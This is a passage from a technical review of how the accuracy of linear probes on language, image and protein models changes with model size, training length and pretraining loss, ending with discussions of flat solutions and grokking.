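| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3–14 | 0.93 | 0.086 |

A Qwen3.5 model with 8 billion parameters would have about the same probe error as the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. Some change between the two generations therefore reduced error about as much as a ninefold increase in size. Qwen1.5, an older generation, had a higher error than every other family at similar sizes. How quickly error falls with size is uncertain for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 because these families cover narrow size ranges, but it falls faster for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 than over any comparable size range in Qwen2.5.

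Training length matters too. Wu and Wei also trained last-token probes for the truth task on 12 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second, and was 0.111 in the released base model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released version. An early checkpoint of the larger model gave a worse probe than the finished smaller model. These probes were still improving late in training, unlike the truthfulness probes on Amber, whose accuracy fluctuated after an early rise. The difference could come from the model, the harder dataset or the much larger number of labels.

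Further training to follow instructions lowered the error again, from 0.111 to 0.096 on the smaller OLMo-3 and from 0.072 to 0.062 on the larger. It also lowered the error at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Since deployed chatbots have had this training, a law fitted to base models will tend to overestimate their error.

Even "size" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One such Qwen3.5 model, with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion used per token, had a probe error of 0.044. The law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion.

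Larger models in a family also have longer representations, as in Image GPT, so their probes have more weights. This does not seem to explain why their probes are more accurate. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear last-token probe with a small neural network, AUROC fell by only 0.001 on average across 13 models. The extra weights should also make overfitting more likely when labels are scarce, yet larger models did better with both 1,000 labels and a million. However, the researchers did not run control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorize.

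The laws relate probe error to the number of parameters. They do not show whether a probe improves because the model predicts text better, or whether two models of different sizes with the same loss would give equally accurate probes.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found the same trend for a different kind of knowledge in an earlier study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave three sizes of Llama-2 the names of places, people and artworks, as well as news headlines. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and the year or date associated with each of the other inputs. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

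| What the probe locates | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Cut in unexplained variation, 7 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
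| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

All six scores rise with size. The gain for places in the world is only 0.03, but the 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.881, so the gain accounts for a quarter of the variation left to explain. For New York, where many of the places are obscure, the gain is much larger in absolute terms, but the probe is still poor. Small neural networks used as probes did little better than linear ones on any of the three models, and sometimes worse.

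The choice of measure can hide even a consistent trend. Gurnee and Tegmark also calculated how often the probe placed some other name closer to the correct location than the name that belonged there. For places around the world, this rate, averaged over countries, was 7.1% with both the 7-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model. For headlines, it improved from 25.8% to 18.2%.

The researchers also probed six Pythia models and again found more accurate probes on the larger ones. Probes on Llama-2 were much more accurate than those on Pythia, even though the largest Pythia they tested has 6.9 billion parameters, almost as many as the smallest Llama-2. They suspect the cause is training data, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

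### Grammar across 59 models

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues compared a much wider range of models on 208 datasets covering the structure of words and sentences, meaning, reasoning, and the organization of longer texts. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on each model's last layer. They ranked the models by win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models in which a model's probe scored higher.

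Win rates rose with model size within two families, from about 20% to 60% for Pythia and from about 40% to 70% for T5. For word and sentence structure, most of the rise came in a jump once models passed 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5. The rise was more gradual for meaning, reasoning and longer texts.

A win rate only ranks models, so these figures do not show how much more accurate the probes became. A model that beats its rivals by a tiny margin on every dataset has a win rate of 100%. Using the last layer may also have affected the results, since Wu and Wei found that the last layer was never the best one on any size of Qwen2.5. Waldis and colleagues checked their probes against random labels, but only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters.

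Model size did not reliably predict probe accuracy when the models had different designs. Pythia and Llama-2 are decoders, which compute each token's representation from that token and the ones before it. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which can also use the tokens that follow. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders had a win rate of 52% and decoders 21%. Probes labelled the part of speech of 20 very common words and punctuation marks more accurately on larger decoders, but even probes on Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters did not match those on encoders with about 110 million.

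The researchers think decoders do worse because the representation of a common word such as "the" varies with the words before it, and the model can't use the words after it. Llama-2 can write fluent text and answer questions, which BERT was not built to do. Ranking these two models by the accuracy of a part-of-speech probe would reflect their reading direction more than their general ability.

### Properties that change little with size

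For some properties, probes on small models are already so accurate that larger models can't improve on them much. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes to identify a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, in 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. For English, linear probes were 90% to 100% accurate on every model and at nearly every layer. The largest models may still represent inflection more clearly, but these accuracies are too close to the maximum to show a difference.

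They also trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". These probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the first layers, but accuracy fell in deeper layers, in one model from 90% to 30%. When the researchers gave each word an arbitrary label instead of its dictionary form, the probes did almost as well. The probes therefore reach high accuracy on this task mostly by memorizing individual words, so a difference in accuracy between two models would be weak evidence about how well they represent language. The 25 models also differ in design and training data, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size even if a trend appeared.

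A more direct test comes from Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, who studied what 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters represent about spelling. Because these models take in tokens rather than letters, a word's last letter is not directly visible to them. The researchers trained linear probes to find it in two places:

- at the tokens of the word itself, in a sentence that asks nothing, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence"
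- at the end of an unfinished sentence that asks for the letter, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is"

No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers took the probe's accuracy and subtracted the accuracy of simple predictors that use only basic facts about each word, such as its length and which letters it contains. The remainder is the accuracy that those facts can't explain.

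When the probe read the end of the question, this remaining accuracy rose clearly with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the word's most frequent letter. When the probe read the word itself, the correlations were 0.47 and −0.05, and neither was statistically significant. Whether the same models show a clear size trend for the same property therefore depends on which token the probe reads.

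Much of the information at the word's own tokens is present before the first layer, so a larger network has less to add there. For the last letter, 73% of the remaining accuracy was present in the token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token. The growth at the end of the question came from the second half of the network and did not appear in the first quarter.

In the smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, probes for the word's last letter beat the simple predictors by 0.307 at the word and 0.257 at the end of the question. In Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, the margin was larger at the end of the question, at 0.434 compared with 0.344 at the word. Acharya and colleagues give three possible reasons why a large model might have more of this information at the end of the question. It may combine information from several pieces of the word, work out the answer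 when asked, or rearrange what it already has into a form that a linear probe can read. Their probe results can't show which of these happens.

The growth at the end of the question also held within model families, so differences between developers are less likely to explain it. The lack of growth at the word is less certain, because the correlation of 0.47 could reflect a real but modest improvement that a study of 16 models was too small to confirm.

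Results differed again when the task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a word. In the first version of this task, the word's length helped to predict the answer, because only a long word is likely to contain the same letter three times. Probes on 2 of the 16 models beat the simple predictors. Acharya and colleagues then rebuilt the task so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer predicted the answer. In this version, probes on 14 models beat the simple predictors when the prompt included three worked examples, and probes on all 16 did so without them. About half of that advantage remained when the prompt did not ask for the count, and the part that depended on the question did not grow significantly with model size.

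## Do larger image and protein models give more accurate probes?

Larger image models usually give more accurate probes, as larger language models do, but the improvement shrinks as models grow, and on some tasks it stops early. The main study of protein models found that most tasks gain little from better pretraining. In both fields, much depends on how closely the probe's task resembles what the model learned in pretraining. (Probe error here is 1 minus accuracy.)

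### Models trained on captioned pictures

CLIP is a method for training an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. OpenAI trained the first CLIP models on private data. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained their own CLIP models on public collections of up to two billion captioned pictures, varying model size, amount of data and length of training. They then trained linear probes on the frozen image encoders, using ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (pictures in 100 classes) and VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks.

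Three of their models saw the same data for the same length of time, 34 billion pictures including repeats:

| Parameters of the image encoder | ImageNet probe | CIFAR-100 probe | VTAB probe | ImageNet after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 million | 76.9% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 82.6% |
| 304 million | 83.5% | 90.1% | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| 632 million | 84.9% | 91.4% | 76.0% | 87.6% |

When Cherti and colleagues plotted probe error against total training compute on logarithmic axes, models trained on the same data fell along a straight line. This is a power law like Wu and Wei's, but in compute instead of model size. The three models above fit it well. Based on the image encoders' compute, the exponent for the ImageNet probe is −0.11 between the first two models and −0.12 between the last two, so each doubling of compute cut the error by about 8%.

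An encoder can use more compute without having more parameters if it divides each picture into more patches. Two of the encoders have about 87 million parameters each and differ mainly in that one uses 49 patches and the other 196. Both were trained the same way on 400 million pictures, and the ImageNet probe scored 74.9% on the first and 78.7% on the second. A 304-million-parameter encoder with 256 patches scored 81.8%, so more than half of the gain from the first encoder to the third came without any increase in parameters. The smallest model in the table also uses the coarser patches, so the table overstates the effect of size alone.

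Longer training can also matter more than size. An encoder with about one billion parameters that processed 13 billion pictures during training scored 84.1% on ImageNet, slightly below the 632-million-parameter encoder that processed 34 billion.

The training data also affected probe accuracy, but not in the same direction for every probe. On ImageNet, OpenAI's 304-million-parameter encoder had a more accurate probe than the open one trained on 400 million pictures (84.4% against 81.8%), but on CIFAR-100 its probe was less accurate (87.1% against 88.0%). Probe accuracy also tracks fine-tuned accuracy less closely when the encoders were trained on different datasets. OpenAI's encoder had a slightly less accurate ImageNet probe than the open 632-million-parameter encoder but scored slightly higher after fine-tuning (87.9% against 87.6%).

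### Models that predict the next patch

Image GPT predicted pictures one pixel at a time. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues at Apple, 2024) describes four models, called AIM, that predict pictures one patch at a time and have 0.6 to 6.5 billion parameters. These models compute a representation for each patch but none for the whole picture, so the researchers used a probe that takes a weighted average of the patch representations, with learned weights, and then applies a linear classifier.

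Larger models had lower held-out loss and higher average probe accuracy on 15 image benchmarks. Loss and ImageNet accuracy also improved together during each training run.

| Parameters | Average of 15 benchmarks, last layer | ImageNet, last layer | ImageNet, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 75.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| 1.2 billion | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 77.6% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
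| 6.5 billion | 77.8% | 82.4% | 84.0% |

Last-layer accuracy seems to level off between the two largest models, rising by only 0.2 points on both measures. At the best layer, ImageNet accuracy rises by 0.7 points between the same two models. Probing layer 20 of 32 instead of the last layer also raised the largest model's average from 77.8% to 79.6%. A researcher who probed only the last layer could mistake a shift of useful information to earlier layers for a plateau in accuracy.

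The average combines very different trends. Accuracy at identifying plant and animal species rose from 64.0% with the smallest model to 70.9% with the largest. On satellite photographs it was already 98.4% with the smallest model and rose only to 98.6%, and on one set of tumour images it fell from 94.3% to 93.6%.

The design may exaggerate the benefit of size in two ways. The smallest model trained on 0.5 trillion patches and the others on 1.2 trillion. The probe also grows with the model. Its averaging step has 2d² + d weights, where d is the length of the representation. That is 4.7 million weights for the smallest model and 33.6 million for the largest.

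Training method can matter more than size. DINOv2, a much smaller encoder trained without labels by a different method, averaged 81.9% on the same 15 benchmarks, although it had the advantage of higher-resolution images.

### The best size for probing and for generating pictures

Newer encoders have appeared since these two studies, and later research has often measured something other than probe accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), for example, fits curves to zero-shot error on ImageNet. In a zero-shot test, the model matches pictures to written class names without a trained classifier. Those curves can't show whether probes on the same models would improve at the same rate.

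More recent evidence on probes comes from Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, who returned to predicting single pixels. Their question was how to spend a fixed amount of compute, which can go towards a larger model or towards training on more pictures. At each of five compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and looked for the best size by three measures:

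- held-out loss
- the accuracy of an ImageNet linear probe on the model's best layer
- the quality of the pictures the model produced when given only the top half

The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.55 for loss, 0.56 for probe accuracy and 0.49 for picture quality. With 100 times more compute, the best model would be 12.6 times larger for loss, 13.2 times for probe accuracy and 9.5 times for picture quality.

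As the compute budget grows, the best model size for loss and the best size for probe accuracy thus grow at nearly the same rate. For generating images, the best model size grows more slowly and the amount of training data grows faster. For a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, Yan and colleagues project that the best model for probing has 3.4 billion parameters and trains on 0.58 billion images, while the best model for generating images has 1.1 billion parameters and trains on 1.47 billion images. A developer who chose the model size by probe accuracy would get a model about three times too large for generating images.

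The researchers checked their fit by training a model with five times more compute than any used in fitting it. They predicted a probe accuracy of 46.39% and measured 46.41%. Their longer-range projections are much less certain. At this resolution, they project 60.1% accuracy with 10²² operations, 69.6% with 10²³ and 79.0% with 10²⁴. The last figure assumes almost 3,000 times more compute than their largest run used. Each tenfold increase adds about 9.5 points, so the trend must eventually flatten, because the same line would pass 100% soon after 10²⁶ operations.

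### How the gains shrink

Larger models already show such a bend. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained image models on up to three billion pictures with automatically produced labels. They then trained linear probes on ImageNet with ten labelled pictures per class. The table shows the results for models trained on all three billion pictures. Counting repeats, each model processed about 16 billion pictures, except the largest, which processed 20 billion. The last column is calculated from their results.

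| Parameters | Probe accuracy | Probe error | Cut in error per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 52.1% | 47.9% | – |
| 22 million | 67.6% | 32.4% | 18% |
| 86 million | 76.8% | 23.2% | 16% |
| 303 million | 81.5% | 18.5% | 12% |
| 1.0 billion | 84.3% | 15.7% | 9% |
| 1.8 billion | 84.9% | 15.1% | 4% |

The last column shrinks at every step, even though the two largest models also have the advantage of slightly smaller patches. Under a pure power law like Wu and Wei's, it would be constant.

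Zhai and colleagues describe the relation between training compute and the lowest error reached with it by a power law with two extra terms:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

E is the error, C is the compute, and a and b work as in an ordinary power law. The constant c is a floor that the error approaches as compute grows. The constant d keeps the error finite when compute is close to zero, since even a model that always guesses the most common class gets some answers right.

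As a toy example, let a = 0.4, b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 1. The error is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 with no compute, 0.4/2 + 0.1 = 0.3 with C = 3, 0.2 with C = 15, and 0.15 with C = 63. Each step halves the gap between the error and its limit of 0.1, but the error itself falls by 40%, then 33%, then 25%.

A particular model can stop improving well above that floor. The 5.5-million-parameter model scored 51.6% after training on 30 million pictures and 52.1% with three billion, so it was too small to benefit much from the extra data. The 303-million-parameter model peaked at 72.2% with 30 million pictures but reached 81.5% with three billion. Developers need to increase model size and training together to stay on the curve.

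### What the floor may mean

ImageNet itself may contribute to the floor. Zhai and colleagues point to evidence that it has a performance ceiling, which mislabelled or ambiguous pictures could produce. But their largest model scored 90.5% after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, compared with 84.9% for a probe trained on ten pictures per class. Most of that 5.6-point gap therefore came from having few labels, or from relying on a linear classifier and frozen representations.

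*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) found another cause. The researchers collected results from more than 4,800 experiments with image models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters, each pretrained to classify pictures from one of two large labelled collections. They compared each model's accuracy on its pretraining task with the accuracy of linear probes on more than 20 other tasks. This directly tests whether probe accuracy tracks model quality, as measured by pretraining accuracy.

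As pretraining accuracy improved, probe accuracy levelled off on most tasks. They modelled the relation as

e_DS = k · (e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_US is the error on the pretraining task ("upstream"), e_DS is the probe's error on the new task ("downstream"), and k and α are constants. The last term, e_IR, is the probe error that would remain if the model made no mistakes on its pretraining task. On many tasks, e_IR was well above zero.

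Abnar and colleagues found that this floor changed with the model's pretraining data and with the number of labelled examples the probe had, with more examples usually lowering it. Bad labels in the new task can't be the only reason for the floor, because then neither change would affect it. The floor therefore depends partly on how well the pretraining task suits the new one.

Results from different layers support this explanation. For tasks similar to pretraining, such as ImageNet, the probe did best on the last layers. Earlier layers worked as well or better for two of the tasks that levelled off early, which were classifying tissue samples from bowel cancer and land use in aerial photographs. On the tissue samples, layers 5 and 6 of a 12-layer model gave better probes than the final representation. The later layers had become better at the pretraining task without adding anything useful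 for classifying the tissue samples.

In controlled experiments, Abnar and colleagues increased model size, the amount of data and the length of training separately. For a given task, plotting probe accuracy against pretraining accuracy gave the same curve whichever of the three they increased, so once they knew a model's pretraining accuracy, its size added little to their prediction of probe accuracy. This supports using probes to track quality within a series of similarly trained models, at least until the curve flattens.

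Other training choices could make models with similar pretraining accuracy differ in probe accuracy, and the best model for one task could be much worse on another. One such choice was the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both research groups found that a stronger penalty on the final classification layer, which researchers discard before training a probe, lowered pretraining accuracy but raised probe accuracy. Abnar and colleagues measured the size of the weights and how clearly each layer separated the classes. They concluded that the penalty moves information from the final layer into the layers below, where the probe can use it.

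### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Many protein language models learn by filling in hidden letters, as BERT does with hidden words. Researchers then train probes on the models' representations to predict a protein's structure or function, because measuring these in a laboratory is slow and expensive.

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments to find out when better pretraining improves those predictions. They used two model families, ESM and CARP, each in three sizes from about 40 to 650 million parameters. For each task, they compared linear probes across sizes, across layers and, for CARP, across checkpoints with different held-out loss. They also trained probes on the raw amino acid sequence and on networks with either random weights or shuffled trained weights.

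Pretraining helped on eight of the ten tests, meaning that the probes beat all three of these controls. What happened with further improvements in the model varied:

| Prediction task | Improves with size? | Improves in deeper layers? | Improves as pretraining loss falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape of the chain (three test sets) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where in a cell the protein ends up | Yes | No | No |
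| Melting temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of several mutations in a virus's shell protein | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of mutations in GB1, an antibody-binding protein (two tests) | No | No | No |

The other two tests were harder versions of the mutation tasks. In one, the researchers trained the probe on viral proteins with a single mutation and tested it on proteins with more mutations, and pretrained models did no better than random ones. In the other, they trained it on only about 400 GB1 examples, and pretrained models did no better than the raw sequence.

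Only the shape of the chain improved on all three counts. The gains from size on the next three tasks are also weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues found that larger random networks also gave better probes on two of these tasks, with similar proportional gains. Part of the improvement can therefore come from network size, regardless of what the network has learned.

Fully fine-tuned models of the same design typically did better on these tasks, so the probes had not reached the highest possible accuracy. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how well each task matches pretraining. Amino acids that affect each other in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. A model can use these patterns to fill in hidden letters, and they also carry information about the protein's structure. They are less helpful for predicting other properties, such as the effects of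 mutations made in a laboratory. On the tasks that stopped improving, accuracy usually levelled off within the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30, so most layers helped only with the pretraining task, as with the tissue samples.

The design of the probes may also have contributed. The probe used each amino acid's representation separately to predict the shape of the chain, but for every other task it used an average over the whole protein, which could blur the effect of changing a few amino acids. The researchers also tried a more flexible probe that learned to weight the amino acids, but on the last layer it did worse than the linear probe on almost every task.

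Li and colleagues also chose their cut-offs for "improves" arbitrarily, and they could not retrain the models to see how much results vary between training runs. Their largest models had about 650 million parameters, while some protein models already had around 100 billion, so the results don't rule out gains at much larger sizes.

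## Can probe accuracy keep rising after loss or benchmark scores level off?

Probe accuracy can keep rising after the loss levels off, at least in models trained on artificial text, for which researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss. There is much less evidence from natural text. Studies of benchmark plateaus also find that networks keep changing internally while their scores stay flat, but most of these studies measure the changes without probes, often in small networks trained on puzzles.

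### How an average can hide learning

Held-out loss is an average over tokens, so an improvement on a few of them barely changes it. Loss is usually given in nats (natural-log units), so a token to which the model gives probability p has a loss of −ln p.

Suppose a model learns which constellation each star belongs to, and this affects its predictions at one token in 10,000. If the probability of the right word at those tokens rises from 0.25 to 0.68, the loss there falls by 1 nat, from about 1.39 to 0.39. The mean loss then falls by 0.0001 nats, which is too small to see on a loss curve that runs from 8 down to 3.

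A probe's test set doesn't reflect how rare a property is in ordinary text. If every test example is about a constellation, probe accuracy could rise from near chance to near perfect while the mean loss changes only in the fourth decimal place. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues studied checkpoints of OPT language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that loss falls unevenly across tokens. At a given perplexity, most of the improvement came from a similar subset of tokens in models of every size, while the loss on the other tokens stagnated or moved up and down.

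In the constellation example, the model's predictions improved, so the loss on those tokens alone would show the gain. A rise in probe accuracy would be harder to detect this way if the model's predictions stayed the same at every token, which could happen because a linear probe measures how accessible information is.

### Text with a known minimum loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu and colleagues looked for this second effect. Nobody knows how predictable natural text is, so researchers can't be sure that a model's loss on it has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues therefore generated text from three sources with known probabilities and calculated the loss of a perfect predictor.

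| Source | How it makes a sentence | What the probe predicts | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grammar | Rules split a hidden symbol into two, again and again, forming a tree that ends in up to 32 tokens | The symbol that covers a span of 32, 16 or 8 tokens (tasks A, B and C) | 3.196 nats |
| Hidden Markov model | A hidden state changes at random and produces a token at each of 16 steps | The hidden state at step 6 or step 10 | 3.758 nats |
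| OPT with 125 million parameters | The model writes 24 tokens, using only the 2,000 most common ones | Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), or whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 1.865 nats |

They trained models to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does. To probe a model, they concatenated its representations of all the tokens in a sentence and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting vector. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that they could compare earlier and later checkpoints fairly.

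### More training at the same loss

In their first comparison, Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had converged, and probe accuracy continued to rise. On the random grammar, accuracy on task C rose by 1.6 percentage points in a model with 235 million parameters. On the hidden Markov text, accuracy for the state at step 10 rose by 4.0 points in a model with 67 million parameters. Accuracy also rose on the OPT text.

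This is direct evidence that probe accuracy can rise during a loss plateau, because the researchers used probes and could compare the loss with its minimum. A 235-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way on the random grammar reached 3.204 nats, which is 0.008 above that minimum. The gap leaves room for 80 rare improvements worth 0.0001 nats each, but these are an unlikely explanation because the probes predicted symbols that help shape every sentence.

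Liu and colleagues found a similar rise on natural text. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and probed it for the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy rose by 1.25 points between 400,000 and 1.4 million steps. The evidence that the loss had levelled off is a plotted curve, and the lowest possible loss isn't known. They note that models trained on real data typically haven't reached that minimum, so a small further fall in the loss could account for some of the gain.

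Image GPT's results at matched loss are not direct evidence either, because its loss was still falling. RoBERTa's late factual gains are not direct evidence because they were not measured with probes.

### Different training methods at the same loss

In the second comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a model to have poor representations. At each step of this adversarial training, they fitted a linear classifier to half of a labelled sample. They then trained the model both to fill in hidden tokens and to make that classifier do badly on the other half.

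They also calculated how well a probe would do on an imaginary model they call a lookup table. It represents each token as the list of correct probabilities for every word that could appear there, so its loss is the lowest possible. The accompanying table shows probe accuracy on the random grammar.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% | 55.7% |
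| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% | – |

The lookup table has the lowest loss and the least accurate probes. A model can therefore predict text perfectly without storing the underlying structure in a form that a linear probe can use. These are extreme cases, because nobody would normally train a model to defeat a probe. They prove that loss does not determine probe accuracy, but they don't show how much probe accuracy varies between models that developers would build.

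A more realistic test used BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The researchers trained a 330-million-parameter model with and without two common safeguards against overfitting, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training). Both versions had a loss of 1.85, but the version with the safeguards scored 84.4% on QNLI and 90.8% on SST-2, while the version without them scored 83.0% and 89.5%. These scores were taken after fine-tuning, so they show a difference in model quality at the same loss but don't measure probe accuracy.

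### Larger models at the same loss

For the third comparison, the researchers trained models of different sizes until their losses were nearly equal. Increasing the size raised probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the random grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. In another series of models trained on the grammar, probe accuracy on task B rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as model size increased from 9 million to 950 million parameters.

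The researchers checked whether longer representations had helped the probes by using random weighted sums to compress every sentence's representation to 512 numbers before fitting the probe. The results did not change. This check makes the comparison stronger than those in most studies of model size, including the Image GPT study.

The losses in that series ranged from 3.204 to 3.208, which is 0.008 to 0.012 above the minimum. The model with the highest loss had about 50% more avoidable loss than the one with the lowest, though their total losses differed by only about 0.1%. Whether the models are equally good predictors depends on which of these differences matters more. Within this range, loss was a poor guide to probe accuracy.

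### Flat and sharp solutions

Liu and colleagues propose that training keeps moving a model towards "flatter" solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and that these solutions have better representations. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which give the curvature of the loss along each weight, so a smaller trace means a flatter solution.

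Suppose two toy models, A and B, have two weights, x and y. Model A has a loss of 3x² + y², and model B has a loss of 0.5x² + 0.5y². Both losses reach their minimum of 0 at x = y = 0. The second derivatives are 6 and 2 for model A, so its trace is 8. They are 1 and 1 for model B, so its trace is 2. Moving both weights by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.04 in model A and 0.01 in model B.

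At first sight, training should stop once the loss reaches its minimum. But text is never fully predictable, so each batch of examples still pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. The noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. When many different settings of the weights give the same minimal loss, this jostling makes the model drift among them. Liu and colleagues prove that the drift follows

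dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr[H(θ)].

Here θ is the model's weights, H is the Hessian, and Γ is the set of all weights that give the minimal loss. The symbol ∇_Γ is the direction within Γ in which the trace rises fastest, so the minus sign means the model moves towards flatter solutions. Each unit of time t covers many training steps. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, in the limit of very small steps. It assumes that the model starts at the minimum and that the solutions form a smooth, connected surface. The drift is slower with larger batches.

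The measurements agree with this account:

- The trace fell as probe accuracy rose after the loss had converged, on the random grammar, the hidden Markov text and OpenWebText.
- On task C, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and the adversarial one 19.3.
- As models grew from 9 to 950 million parameters, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers treated each small model as a large one with duplicated weights.

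These are correlations between quantities that mostly move steadily in one direction. A better test would be to make a model flatter on purpose. The researchers did this on BookCorpus with sharpness-aware minimization, which recovered all of the lost accuracy on QNLI and about half on SST-2. But this was accuracy after fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that flatness improves probe accuracy.

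Their proof that flatness improves representations applies to a much simpler case, a one-layer network that fills in a missing bracket in a balanced string. The network can do this by counting opening and closing brackets, or by combining many random features whose errors cancel out. Both solutions predict the bracket perfectly, but the flattest one is counting, which also works on strings that aren't balanced.

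Other properties of a solution may matter too. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that looks for weights close to the best ones for each source of data, such as code or mathematics. In language models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, the method left the pretraining loss nearly unchanged but improved results on other tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model gained up to 15% in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results support the claim that models with equal loss can differ in quality, and they come from larger models than those of Liu and colleagues, but they are based on benchmarks rather than probes.

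### After a perfect score on the training examples

The best-known case of late improvement is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on artificial tasks and found that a network's accuracy on new examples can stay at chance long after it has memorized its training examples, then rise to 100%. Training accuracy is at its ceiling throughout this delay, so it can't be used to predict the rise.

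In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

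The finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles, much like adding hours on a clock face. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours are 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network does this on five circles at once, going around each at a different rate. For each possible answer c, it calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs and w is the rate for that circle. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, and the network adds up the results from all five circles.

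Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to track the network's progress in two ways. They measured the loss with everything except the five key rates removed, which showed how well the circular method worked alone, and with only those five rates removed, which showed how well the network did without that method. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network had gradually built the general method while still relying on memorized answers, and accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorized part.

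Neither measure is a probe, because the researchers altered the network's computation instead of training a classifier on its representations. They also had to understand the finished network before they could define the measures. This is typical of such progress measures, which researchers then apply to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI. A probe needs only labelled examples, so developers could use it during a training run. To test whether probe accuracy also rises during the delay, researchers could train a probe at each checkpoint to predict the combined angle for a + b.

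Grokking also depends on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues found that it did not occur without regularization, such as weight decay, which discourages memorizing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial tasks. They trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. A network that keeps training after a perfect score therefore won't necessarily grok.

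### Learning sentence structure late

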